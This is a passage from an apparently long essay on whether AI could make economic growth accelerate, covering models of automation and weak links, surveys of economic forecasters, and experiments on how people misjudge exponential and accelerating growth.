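Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether falling birth rates had already done the expected harm to economic growth. They compared birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with growth from 1970 to 2020, when people born around 1950 were of working age. They adjusted for each country's initial income and its numbers of younger and older workers.

Countries with lower birth rates in 1950 had higher output per working-age adult by 2020, by about 26% for each one fewer birth per 100 people. Total output was about the same, so the gain per worker made up for the smaller number of workers. Wages in local areas of the United States showed a similar but weaker pattern.

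As an explanation, Acemoglu and colleagues propose that employers who cannot find young workers invest in machines that replace them. Countries with fewer births had more labour-saving patents, more capital and more high-tech exports. Data on deaths in the Second World War also support this explanation. Military deaths, which were mostly of young men, were associated with higher income later, while civilian deaths were associated with lower income. But countries that lost many civilians had often also been invaded and bombed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a smaller population.

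The international result is also fragile. When the researchers controlled for education, urbanisation and region together, the 26% shrank to about 4%, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a version with two 25-year periods, the effect fell by more than half when they compared each country only with itself, and was no longer statistically significant. They reply that two periods per country are too few for such a test. There is therefore good reason to doubt that low birth rates have hurt growth so far, but weaker evidence that they have helped it.

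The economist Noah Smith objects on Noahpinion that fewer people also means fewer customers, which reduces the incentive to innovate. He cites an earlier study, co-written by Acemoglu, in which population growth increased innovation in medicines.

The findings and Jones's argument are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A country with few children can still use ideas from elsewhere, so comparisons between countries cannot show what happens when the number of potential researchers falls in all of them at once. Past declines in births also slowed population growth in most countries without reversing it, but much larger changes are coming. In its summary of the study, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative expects China's working-age population to fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100, and leaves open whether the country's heavy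 investment in robots can make up for the loss.

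## Whether AI could make growth accelerate again

Davidson's report examines what would happen if AI restored the feedback loop between people and ideas that ended with the demographic transition. Firms can order more computers and robots, but not more people. If these machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, extra output would again increase the supply of labour.

The argument has four premises:

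- AI becomes able to do nearly all the work that people do, in production and in research, at lower cost.
- Firms invest part of their output in more AI workers, so the supply of labour grows with output.
- Doubling labour, capital and technology together more than doubles output, because ideas are nonrival.
- This gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Models that economists built to explain 20th-century growth also predict explosive growth once capital can easily replace labour, so the conclusion does not depend on Kremer's theory of the distant past. Davidson argues that because growth has risen enormously before, even people who trust none of these models have no grounds for ruling out another rise unless they have a better theory.

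### Why more machines are not enough

A small model shows what AI would have to change. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year to wear, and starts with capital worth two and a half years of output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the same three values. If machines need workers, and the number of workers and the level of technology are fixed, then

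output = constant × K^(1/3),

where K is capital. Capital grows by 3% in the first year and output by 1%. Each further machine adds less, until investment only just replaces what wears out. Output levels off 26% above its starting point.

If machines need no workers, a second factory adds as much as the first:

output = A × K, and growth rate of K = s × A − δ.

Here A is the level of technology, s the share of output invested and δ the rate at which capital wears out. If A stays at its initial 0.4, capital grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or a steady 3% a year, which is exponential growth. Growth accelerates only if A also rises. Once A has doubled, capital grows by 11% a year.

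In the last version, machines also do the research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones estimates for the whole US economy (a β of 3), research effort grows at the same rate as capital, and technology initially improves by 1% a year.

| Version | Output growth at first | After 50 years | Reaches 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need workers, technology fixed | 1% | 0.1% | Never |
| Machines replace workers, technology fixed | 3% | 3% | Never |
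| Machines replace workers, technology improves by 1% a year | 4% | 9% | After about 145 years |
| Machines replace workers and researchers | 4% | 13% | After about 66 years |

In the third version, output stays finite at every date, but in the fourth it becomes infinite about 15 years after growth passes 30%. The dates are measured from the day when machines can do everything and are not forecasts. They are also sensitive to the assumptions. For example, investing 40% of output instead of 20% would immediately raise growth in the second version from 3% to 11%.

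AI could make growth accelerate even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits output however many machines there are. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) simulates an economy with a constant workforce, machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of the paper's chart after about 70 years. Capital ended up with nearly all the income, but wages were still growing by 200% a year by year 80 because output grew faster than labor's share of it shrank. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes.

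### Tasks that hold back the rest

The first premise fails if people still have to do some essential tasks. Davidson gives the example of a cheese sandwich. If a person has to assemble the sandwiches, their number is limited by how fast that person works, however quickly machines make the bread and cheese. In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, the whole economy works this way, and growth ends up depending on "what is essential but hard to improve".

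This would explain why a century of automation did not speed up growth. Farming became vastly more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so farming shrank as a share of the economy until further productivity gains there hardly affected total output. The same may be happening with computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that people now have at their desks roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

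Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output weak links. They calculate how much GDP would rise if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities while nothing else changed:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

In this formula, s is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the paper sets at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by only 0.9%. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might make up a third of GDP, and unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by 19% (the paper gives 18%).

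The second figure underestimates what such AI would do, because it is calculated with nothing else changed, which leaves half the workforce idle. If those workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same model would give a gain of about 48%, which is larger but still finite.

Jones and Tonetti also examine the sources of past productivity growth. They find that in US private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Most of the benefit came from handing more tasks over to machines. Had that process stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to establish which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they describe this measurement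 as heroic. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then simulate the future in a model where automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines improve as fast as they have in business generally, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth is 4.2% at the start, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

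Davidson accepts that a single task could eventually hold back everything else but thinks explosive growth could come first. Suppose care is the only work that cannot be automated. While care is a small part of GDP, rapid growth in everything else makes total GDP grow rapidly too, and the explosion ends only when most spending goes to care. Growth can also keep accelerating even if automation is never complete. If machines take over half of the remaining tasks in one year, two-thirds of the rest in the next and three-quarters of what is left in the year after, they do 50%, then 83%, then 96% of all tasks. People may also reorganise work to avoid a task that is hard to automate. The model of Aghion, Jones and Jones handles this badly, because in that model new tasks can only lower output.

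Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly dispute the speed. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation could come sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. Past data cannot settle how serious the constraint is, because they show how well machines substituted for people when machines could do only some of the work, and AI might change that.

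### Harder ideas, slow processes and limited wants

In the last row of the table, growth accelerates even though research productivity falls at the steep rate measured for the US economy, because the number of machine researchers rises faster and faster. Davidson finds the same in a range of models.

The result changes if AI does all the research but people still have to make the goods. Capital, and therefore research effort, can then grow only as fast as technology. With a β of 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to a quarter. Davidson's best reply is that AI researchers would also work on automating production, so the result again depends on whether any tasks resist automation. He also notes that the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in the fields that produce AI. For machine-learning software, β is about 0.15, close to the figure for computer chips.

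Physical processes could take longer to speed up, since opening mines, running experiments and adopting discoveries all take time. Davidson answers with examples of fast growth: China's economy grew by 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, some businesses grow by 30% a year, and bacteria can double in ten minutes. These are not close parallels to the world economy, because a fast-growing business draws workers and supplies from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole can't do, and bacteria in a dish start with their food already in place.

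In the small model, an economy that invests 20% of its output can grow by 30% a year only if its capital produces output equal to its own value in about seven months, compared with thirty months today. If the economy invests half its output, its capital can take seventeen months. Factories, power stations and robots would have to be able to build their own replacements within a year or so. This would not obviously violate the laws of physics, but cheaper mental work alone would not make it happen. Davidson thinks the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth is below one half, though he says he spent very little time on the question.

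Governments might also restrict the use of AI. The usual reply is that one country allowing it would be enough for growth to accelerate. A country with 1% of world output that grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would account for half of world output in about 20 years. But it would need to buy materials from the other countries throughout that time.

The same goes for a preference for human carers, priests or athletes, since a group without that preference could grow explosively on its own. Davidson also doubts that everyone would let the share of spending that goes to automated work, including weapons, fall towards zero.

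Demand could also slow growth if people spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever gets cheaper. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, but this lowered overall growth by only about 0.1% a year. But the combined share of six information-technology categories rose as their prices fell. Nordhaus also saw no sign that people had enough and were wondering how to fill their leisure. John Maynard Keynes had expected in 1930 that technology would soon bring them to that point.

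### The odds of explosive growth

Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Together these gave a chance of explosive growth by 2100 of more than 10%. In an appendix, he put his own estimate at about 30%. He thought slower growth was the most likely outcome without such AI.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu weighed a dozen arguments on both sides and arrived at higher odds, putting the chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They mainly criticize the objections for rarely including numbers. Someone who says that land or energy will limit growth needs to show that the limit lies below 30% a year, not merely that it exists. This is a fair demand, but it applies to both sides, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn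 that the models have never been tested under such conditions.

Later work has not narrowed the range. Jones and Tonetti list a 2025 study by Epoch AI among several that find explosive growth is possible if AI automates both production and research. In one such model, by the economist Anton Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can match most workers.

### Signs of an approaching singularity

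Nordhaus's model implies that if machines were starting to replace labour on a large scale, several familiar statistics should already be changing. His 2017 draft uses six tests to look for these changes in American data.

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace workers (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, with estimates close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
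| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | No, the ratio has fallen slowly |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a growing share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity is surging outside information technology, where official statistics would still reveal it | No |

The published version, Nordhaus (2021), has seven tests. By Davidson's count, five point away from explosive growth and two point towards it, at a pace that would bring it around 2100. That date comes from extending trends in a straight line. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years.

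The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) provides the latest American figures for two of the tests. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and the rise over the whole year was 2.4%, revised from the 2.1% first reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a slump but remains within its old range. Output per hour is also not quite the measure Nordhaus used, because it rises whenever firms install more equipment.

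The income test looks more positive. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If the remaining 47.3% kept rising at Nordhaus's pace, it would reach 80% in about 2096, so a decade of new data has barely changed his projected date. But as he warned, housing and measurement errors may explain part of the earlier rise. The new low in workers' share also need not be due to AI.

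Output growth has not been unusual. The same businesses have increased their output by 2.7% a year since late 2019, already far below Jones and Tonetti's fast case. The fourth and fifth tests depend on whether investment has changed the make-up of the capital stock, which cannot be determined from quarterly productivity data.

It is unclear how much warning such signs would give. Davidson took them as evidence against explosive growth before 2040 but not later in the century. Some may not appear. In Jones and Tonetti's central simulation, growth accelerates while capital's share of income stays near 37%, because machines become cheaper as fast as they take over new tasks. Productivity growth is the more dependable sign because every version of the argument requires it.

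### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed several groups about the American economy. The groups included 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title. The median forecast in every group was that GDP would grow by 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

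As a group, the AI company employees in this survey did not expect explosive growth, though some of their chief executives have predicted it. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Even then, the economists expected growth of only 3.5%, and the experts as a whole about 4%. Karger and colleagues found that the disagreement was mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. The survey closed in February 2026, before the latest jump in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

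Estimates that start from particular tasks are mostly lower still. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both estimates are based on what AI could do a few years ago, so they are of little use for judging systems that could do most jobs.

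The economists' forecasts have plenty of precedent. Growth of 3.5% or 4% would resemble the decades after the Second World War, and American incomes kept rising at a steady 2% through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. There is no precedent for growth of 30%. Even China, which could copy the rest of the world's technology, grew at only about a third of that rate at its fastest. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out 3% growth in 1750, when no one had seen more than 0.3%. He is right that growth has exceeded its previous range before, but that shows only that such a rise is possible. To reach 30% by 2100, growth would also have to increase tenfold in less time than it ever has.

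The precedents for steady growth all involve machines that needed people to work alongside them, so they support the economists as long as machines still do. In the rapid scenario, AI largely doesn't need people. The forecast of 3.5% for that scenario depends on weak links holding back an economy in which AI outperforms people at most tasks, and no period in the record resembles such an economy.

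## Experiments on how people judge fast growth

Judging a growth forecast is hard without a sense of what a given rate implies after thirty or a hundred years. Psychologists have tested this sense since the 1970s, mostly with quantities that grow at a constant rate, and found that most people expect far too little growth. This error is called exponential growth bias. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, defined it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Someone who adds 1.7% of the original income every year would expect American income per person to grow 4.4-fold in two centuries, but compounding at that rate produces 29-fold growth.

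### Continuing a series of numbers

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a rising yearly index of pollution, such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should reach 22,026. Participants had to answer by intuition.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the results with a simple model. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b every year, people forecast as if it multiplied by

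α × e^(β × b).

Here β is the share of the growth that people take into account, and α is their general willingness to name large numbers. For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution example, b is 1. If α is also 1, a β of 0.2 gives a forecast of about 400, less than 2% of the correct answer. A β of 0.04 gives 181, hardly more than the last value on the graph. Participants differed mostly in α. Raising α to 1.2 increases the forecast of 400 to 1,000, still less than 5% of the correct answer.

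In 1979 Wagenaar and Han Timmers replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading over a pond. People still underestimated the growth, so the abstractness of numbers is not the only cause of the error.

Giving people more data made their forecasts worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same rise from 3 to 148 as three, five or seven numbers, and gave them 20 seconds for each problem. The typical answers in the table come from equations the researchers fitted to the results. The correct answer is about 8,100 in every row.

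| Numbers shown | Students' typical answer | Last increase, repeated | Simplest polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 20, 148 | 780 | 404 | 737 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 440 | 520 | 2,625 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | 320 | 580 | 4,035 |

The last column tests a proposal by the psychologist G. V. Jones that people fit the simplest polynomial, a curve built from powers of time, through the points they see. Forecasts would then rise with the number of points, but they fell. Assuming that people repeat the last increase also gives the wrong pattern. Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that people judge growth from a few early differences between neighbouring numbers. Showing more numbers makes those differences smaller, so the growth looks weaker.

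### Savings, loans and infections

People make the same error with money. In 2011 McKenzie and Liersch reported that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, and so underestimated how much it costs to start late. Someone who saves $1,000 a year at 5% interest has about $121,000 after 40 years. Someone who starts ten years later deposits $10,000 less and ends up with about $66,000, which is 45% less. If savings grew in a straight line, the delay would reduce the final sum by only 25%.

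Borrowers make a related mistake when they estimate interest rates. Suppose a shop lends someone $1,000 for furniture, to be repaid in twelve monthly payments of $100. The interest comes to $200, so the rate looks like 20%, but it is about 35% a year because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. In 2009, Stango and Zinman used American household surveys to compare people's errors on such questions with their finances. Households with larger underestimates borrowed more and saved less, even after adjustment for income, education and other differences. This is a correlation, and something else about these households might explain both the errors and the debts.

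In a 2016 study, the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers. They estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether.

People also misjudged exponential growth outside finance, during the coronavirus pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run in the United States in the second half of March 2020, when confirmed cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants estimated the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and lay almost on a straight line. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, although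 their guesses for the early days were higher. Participants could have seen the real figures in the news, so the study tested memory as well as judgement.

Not every experiment finds a bias. *Children's intuitive mathematics* (2007) reports that, in a sample of 160 people, 13-year-olds and adults estimated exponential growth in line with the correct values. Even nine-year-olds recognised that it led to much larger results than linear growth. So adults can grasp compounding in some tasks, and the size of the error depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the growth.

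### What helps

One simple remedy is to state a doubling time instead of a percentage. Schonger and Sele used both in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, published in 2020. In one question, 974 people have caught a disease, and participants estimate when the number will reach a million. One version gives the growth rate as 9% a day, and the other gives a doubling time of eight days. The answer is about 80 days. This is easy to work out from the doubling time, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, but working it out from the percentage takes a logarithm. Someone who adds 9% of 974, or 88 cases, every day would expect the millionth case after 31 years.

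In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele asked participants how much a cut in the growth rate would achieve. Participants vastly underestimated the effect, though less so when they saw doubling times. They made this error even though they were highly educated and knew that people underestimate exponential growth.

Doubling times are less helpful when growth accelerates, because a forecaster who keeps using today's doubling time will still predict too little.

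Logarithmic charts turn exponential growth into a straight line, which people extend well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue linear and exponential trends on scatterplots, by pointing or by naming a number. Participants continued straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, apparently because they sometimes mistook it for a quadratic curve, which bends upward less sharply. The bias was smaller on a logarithmic scale, with a noise-free curve, and among people who knew more mathematics. A team led by Florian Hutzler and Stefan Hawelka also found that logarithmic charts made the pandemic's growth easier to understand (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, as described in the University of Salzburg's *Covid 19 how to clearly communicate the significance of exponential growth*).

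In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues found that logarithmic charts make it harder to compare amounts. They showed people a chart of COVID-19 deaths and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. About 84% answered correctly from a linear chart, but only 41% from a logarithmic one. A logarithmic chart compresses large differences, so a week with many more deaths can look much like the week before. Logarithmic charts are still useful for extending a trend, which is a different task, and they are better suited to showing where growth is heading than how much has already happened.

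Another approach is to invert the statistic, so that it falls as the quantity grows. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. The correct value five years after the last one shown is 3, and their model estimates that a typical student would answer about 10. That is too high by a factor of four, whereas the typical forecast for the rising series was too low by a factor of 55. About a quarter of the students who predicted values got them right. Other students predicted when a series would reach a given level, and at least three-quarters of them were off by no more than two years.

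The improvement was smaller with graphs. Another 27 students compared pairs of curves, one that started fast and then flattened and one that started slowly and then steepened. Both would reach the edge of the chart at the same moment, but in 67% of cases the students expected the flattening curve to get there first. The result was about the same whether the flattening curve was the falling or the rising one of the pair. A flattening curve bends most sharply at the start, where people can see it, while a steepening curve does so in the part they have to imagine.

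Population growth can be presented as a fall in land per person, and inflation as a fall in the amount of petrol that a dollar buys. Under hyperbolic growth with B at 1, land per person falls by the same amount every year. People extend straight lines accurately, so this should be the easiest way to show them an accelerating population, but these experiments did not test it.

### Instruction, expertise and confidence

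In their second study, Lammers and colleagues warned some participants that many people wrongly assume that cases grow at a constant pace, and that American cases were doubling every three days. The warning improved participants' estimates of past cases and raised their support for social distancing. But it also included the growth rate, so participants may have used that figure without understanding compounding any better.

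The third study is more informative because all participants received the current number of cases and the doubling time, which was three days. Some estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead directly, while others first estimated it at three-day intervals. Cases double five times in 15 days, which multiplies them by 32. The group that estimated in steps gave final estimates 173% higher than the other group's and was more supportive of restrictions.

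This seems to contradict Wagenaar and Sagaria, who had found that forecasting year by year was no better than forecasting in one leap. The results probably differ because their participants had to work out the growth rate themselves. Someone who believes that a quantity grows by 22% a year when it grows by 172% will only repeat the mistake at each smaller step. Once people know that cases double every three days, smaller steps help them apply the rule.

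The evidence on how much expertise helps is mixed. Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer found in 2009 that experts as well as laypeople misjudged the effects of economic growth, but Ciccione and colleagues found that knowing mathematics helped. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) separated arithmetic mistakes, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual mistakes, such as not knowing what to calculate, which it can't. Participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy even though they earned money for good answers.

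In a 2017 paper on this overconfidence, Levy and Tasoff offered some participants a spreadsheet to help with growth problems and measured how much they would pay for it. Participants offered $4.59 on average, although the spreadsheet did not improve their performance. Levy and Tasoff also found that people who consistently treated exponential growth as linear were especially confident. Such people have little reason to look for help and may pay for help that does not work.

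### Why people guess too low

The simplest explanation, that people add when they should multiply, fits only some of the results. It matches the nearly straight line of coronavirus estimates and the expected growth of retirement savings, but not the falling series. Extending the drop from 1,097 to 403 in a straight line would take the index below zero within a year, whereas students expected it to fall too slowly. The answers to the series with three and seven numbers also moved in the opposite direction from what repeated addition would predict.

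Anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little, is a better explanation. A forecaster who stays too close to the last value will be too low for a rising series and too high for a falling one. The errors are smaller for falling series because the answer must lie between the last value and zero, while a rising series has no upper limit. Anchoring less easily explains why forecasts changed with the number of points, since the last value was always 148. People probably use several shortcuts, and the task affects which one dominates.

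A third possible explanation is lack of practice. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, points out that everyday quantities mostly grow in proportion. For example, a bath that runs for twice as long uses twice as much water. If this is the reason, experience should help. In 1983 Gideon Keren asked Canadians and Israelis to estimate future prices from a given rate of inflation. Israel then had far higher inflation than Canada. Both groups underestimated the price rises, but Israelis did so by much less. This result supports the idea that feedback from daily life matters, but the two countries differed in many other ways.

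### Prices that rose faster than exponentially

Few experiments have tested accelerating growth directly. The most relevant one comes from finance, and Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, reanalysed its results. Six groups of six people forecast the price of an imaginary asset over 50 rounds and earned money for accuracy. The asset paid a dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was 3/0.05, or 60. But the market price depended only on the participants' own forecasts:

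price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05.

Participants did not know this formula. Prices rose far above 60 in five of the six groups, and Hüsler and colleagues analysed the three with the longest bubbles. They measured the excess price, meaning the price minus 60, and fitted

growth rate = a + b × excess price.

This has the same form as Yakovenko's equation for population after 3000 BCE, with a constant part and a part that rises with the level. In all three groups, b was close to zero early in the bubble, when growth was roughly exponential, and clearly positive later. Hüsler and colleagues conclude that participants kept raising their expectations as the price rose, which would mean people can extrapolate acceleration.

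The price formula makes this conclusion less secure. Participants knew prices only up to two rounds before the one they were forecasting. Suppose the excess price has been growing by 10% a round and everyone expects it to keep growing at that rate. Their forecasts are then 21% above the last excess price they know. Dividing 1.21 by 1.05 gives actual growth of 15%. If everyone now expects 15% growth to continue, the excess price grows by 26% in the next round. Prices accelerate even though nobody predicted acceleration. For growth to stay at 10%, participants would have to expect only 7.5%, less than they had just seen.

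The experiment shows that people will follow an accelerating price a long way up. Participants knew that forecasts could not exceed 1,000, but their forecasts did not level off well before that limit, although Hüsler and colleagues had expected them to. The experiment is weaker evidence that anyone foresaw the acceleration, because the analysis covers market prices and not the accuracy of individual forecasts. A more direct test would show people an accelerating series that their own answers could not influence.

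*Time pressure reduces financial bubbles* (Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra, 2024) reports a forecasting experiment that varied how long participants had to decide. Under strong time pressure, participants used simple strategies and prices stayed closer to the fundamental value. With more time, they extrapolated trends, which reinforced the rise in prices and did not make their judgments of the asset's value more accurate.

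Early acceleration is also very hard to see. Hüsler and colleagues compare two imaginary bubbles, one growing at a constant rate and the other accelerating. Both start at an excess price of 60 and initially grow by about 10% a round. Their excess prices stay within about 1% of each other for the first ten rounds. By round 23, the constant-rate bubble has reached 537, while the accelerating one has reached 739 and is growing by 16% a round.

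### What one lifetime reveals

In economic history, the equivalent of those first ten rounds lasted many generations. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2016) fits world output between 1000 and 1955 with a hyperbola whose singularity falls in 1972. B is 1, so the growth rate on the curve is one divided by the number of years left until 1972. The table uses this curve to calculate the growth someone could have experienced in the fifty years before 1400, 1700 and 1900. For the fifty years before 2000, it uses Roodman's data, with average growth in the 1950s and 1990s as the starting and final rates.

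| Period | Growth in output | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end | Extra output due to acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1350–1400 | 9% | 0.16% | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| 1650–1700 | 18% | 0.31% | 0.37% | 1.4% |
| 1850–1900 | 69% | 0.82% | 1.39% | 12% |
| 1950–2000 | Almost sevenfold | 4.7% | 3.1% | None |

The last column compares output at the end of each period with what it would have been if the starting rate had never changed. In 1400 the difference was 0.3%, far less than the effect of one bad harvest. Real history was also much rougher than the curve, so nobody alive then could have noticed that growth was speeding up. On this curve, the growth rate doubles each time the time left until 1972 halves. Until the 19th century, that took longer than anyone could live. It took 286 years from 1400, 136 years from 1700 and 36 years from 1900.

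People alive today have instead experienced slowing growth. Output grew enormously in the second half of the 20th century, but its growth rate fell, so even someone who remembered those fifty years perfectly would not remember growth accelerating.

Missing the acceleration can cause a much larger error than exponential growth bias. Suppose someone in 1700 knew that world output was growing by 0.37% a year and wanted to forecast output in 1950. Adding the same amount every year gives a 1.9-fold increase, and compounding correctly gives a 2.5-fold increase. The actual increase was about thirteenfold, so compounding correctly at a constant rate would have removed very little of the error.

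### Why a smooth curve seems to start suddenly

A chart of all of economic history creates a different illusion. Roodman likens his plot of gross world product since 10,000 BCE to a hockey stick, with a long flat handle and a steep blade. If the chart were one metre tall, with the top at 2019's $74 trillion, output in 10,000 BCE would be a fiftieth of a millimetre above the bottom. Output in 1820, at $741 billion, would be only one centimetre up, although the economy had already grown more than 460-fold, which is almost nine of its fifteen and a half doublings. An ordinary chart hides this growth because it gives equal height to equal numbers of dollars.

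The apparent starting point also depends on where the chart ends. Suppose growth seems to begin when the line reaches a tenth of its final height. On Nielsen's hyperbola, output is inversely proportional to the time left until the singularity in 1972, so the line reaches that height when ten times as many years are left as at the chart's end. If the chart ends in 1950, 22 years before the singularity, growth seems to begin 220 years before the singularity, in 1752. If a chart of the same curve ends in 1900, growth seems to begin in 1252.

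The first of these dates, 1752, is close to the usual one for the Industrial Revolution, although nothing special happens to the curve that year. A sharp bend on an ordinary chart is therefore not evidence of a break. Whether the Industrial Revolution changed anything is a separate dispute about the data.

### Extending a curve for too long

Someone who has learned to expect acceleration can make the opposite error and extend a curve after its cause has ended. The 1960 population formula failed in this way when families began to have fewer children. By 1955, Nielsen's hyperbola had matched world output for more than nine centuries. Extending it to 1970 gives growth of 8% in 1960 and 14% in 1965, and an 8.5-fold increase in output between 1955 and 1970, when output in fact roughly doubled.

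Nielsen fitted similar curves to several regions, and most of them stopped matching the data at a similar stage. The table gives the approximate year when each region's growth fell below its curve, and the growth rate the curve had reached by then.

| Region | Growth slowed around | Singularity of the curve | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former USSR | 1870 | 1897 | 3.7% |
| Eastern Europe | 1890 | 1915 | 4.0% |
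| Western Europe | 1900 | 1929 | 3.4% |
| Africa | 1950 | 1972 | 4.5% |
| World | 1955 | 1972 | 5.9% |

Nielsen chose the end of each fit after seeing the data, so the dates are approximate, but none of these curves still fit the data by the time growth reached 6% a year. The hyperbolas stopped fitting when growth had become fast enough for people to notice, which is also when people are most tempted to extend them.

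Low forecasts are not always a sign of bias, because real growth usually slows eventually, and people who expect this will predict less than an exponential formula does. Forecasting researchers call this trend damping. Timmers and Wagenaar tried to exclude it by asking what would happen if nothing stopped the trend, but participants may not have fully accepted that condition. Outside the laboratory, growth rarely continues unchecked for long. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020. People who thought in straight lines were badly wrong about the next two weeks, but assuming that cases would keep doubling every three days would also have been wrong over the next two months, since the total would have exceeded the country's population in early May.

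Forecasters also can't safely assume that every curve will flatten. Asia's output followed a hyperbola with a singularity in 2040 until about 1950, then grew faster than the curve for several decades. A forecaster who had seen growth in Europe fall below its curve half a century earlier, and expected the same in Asia, would have failed to predict the fastest growth in the region's history.
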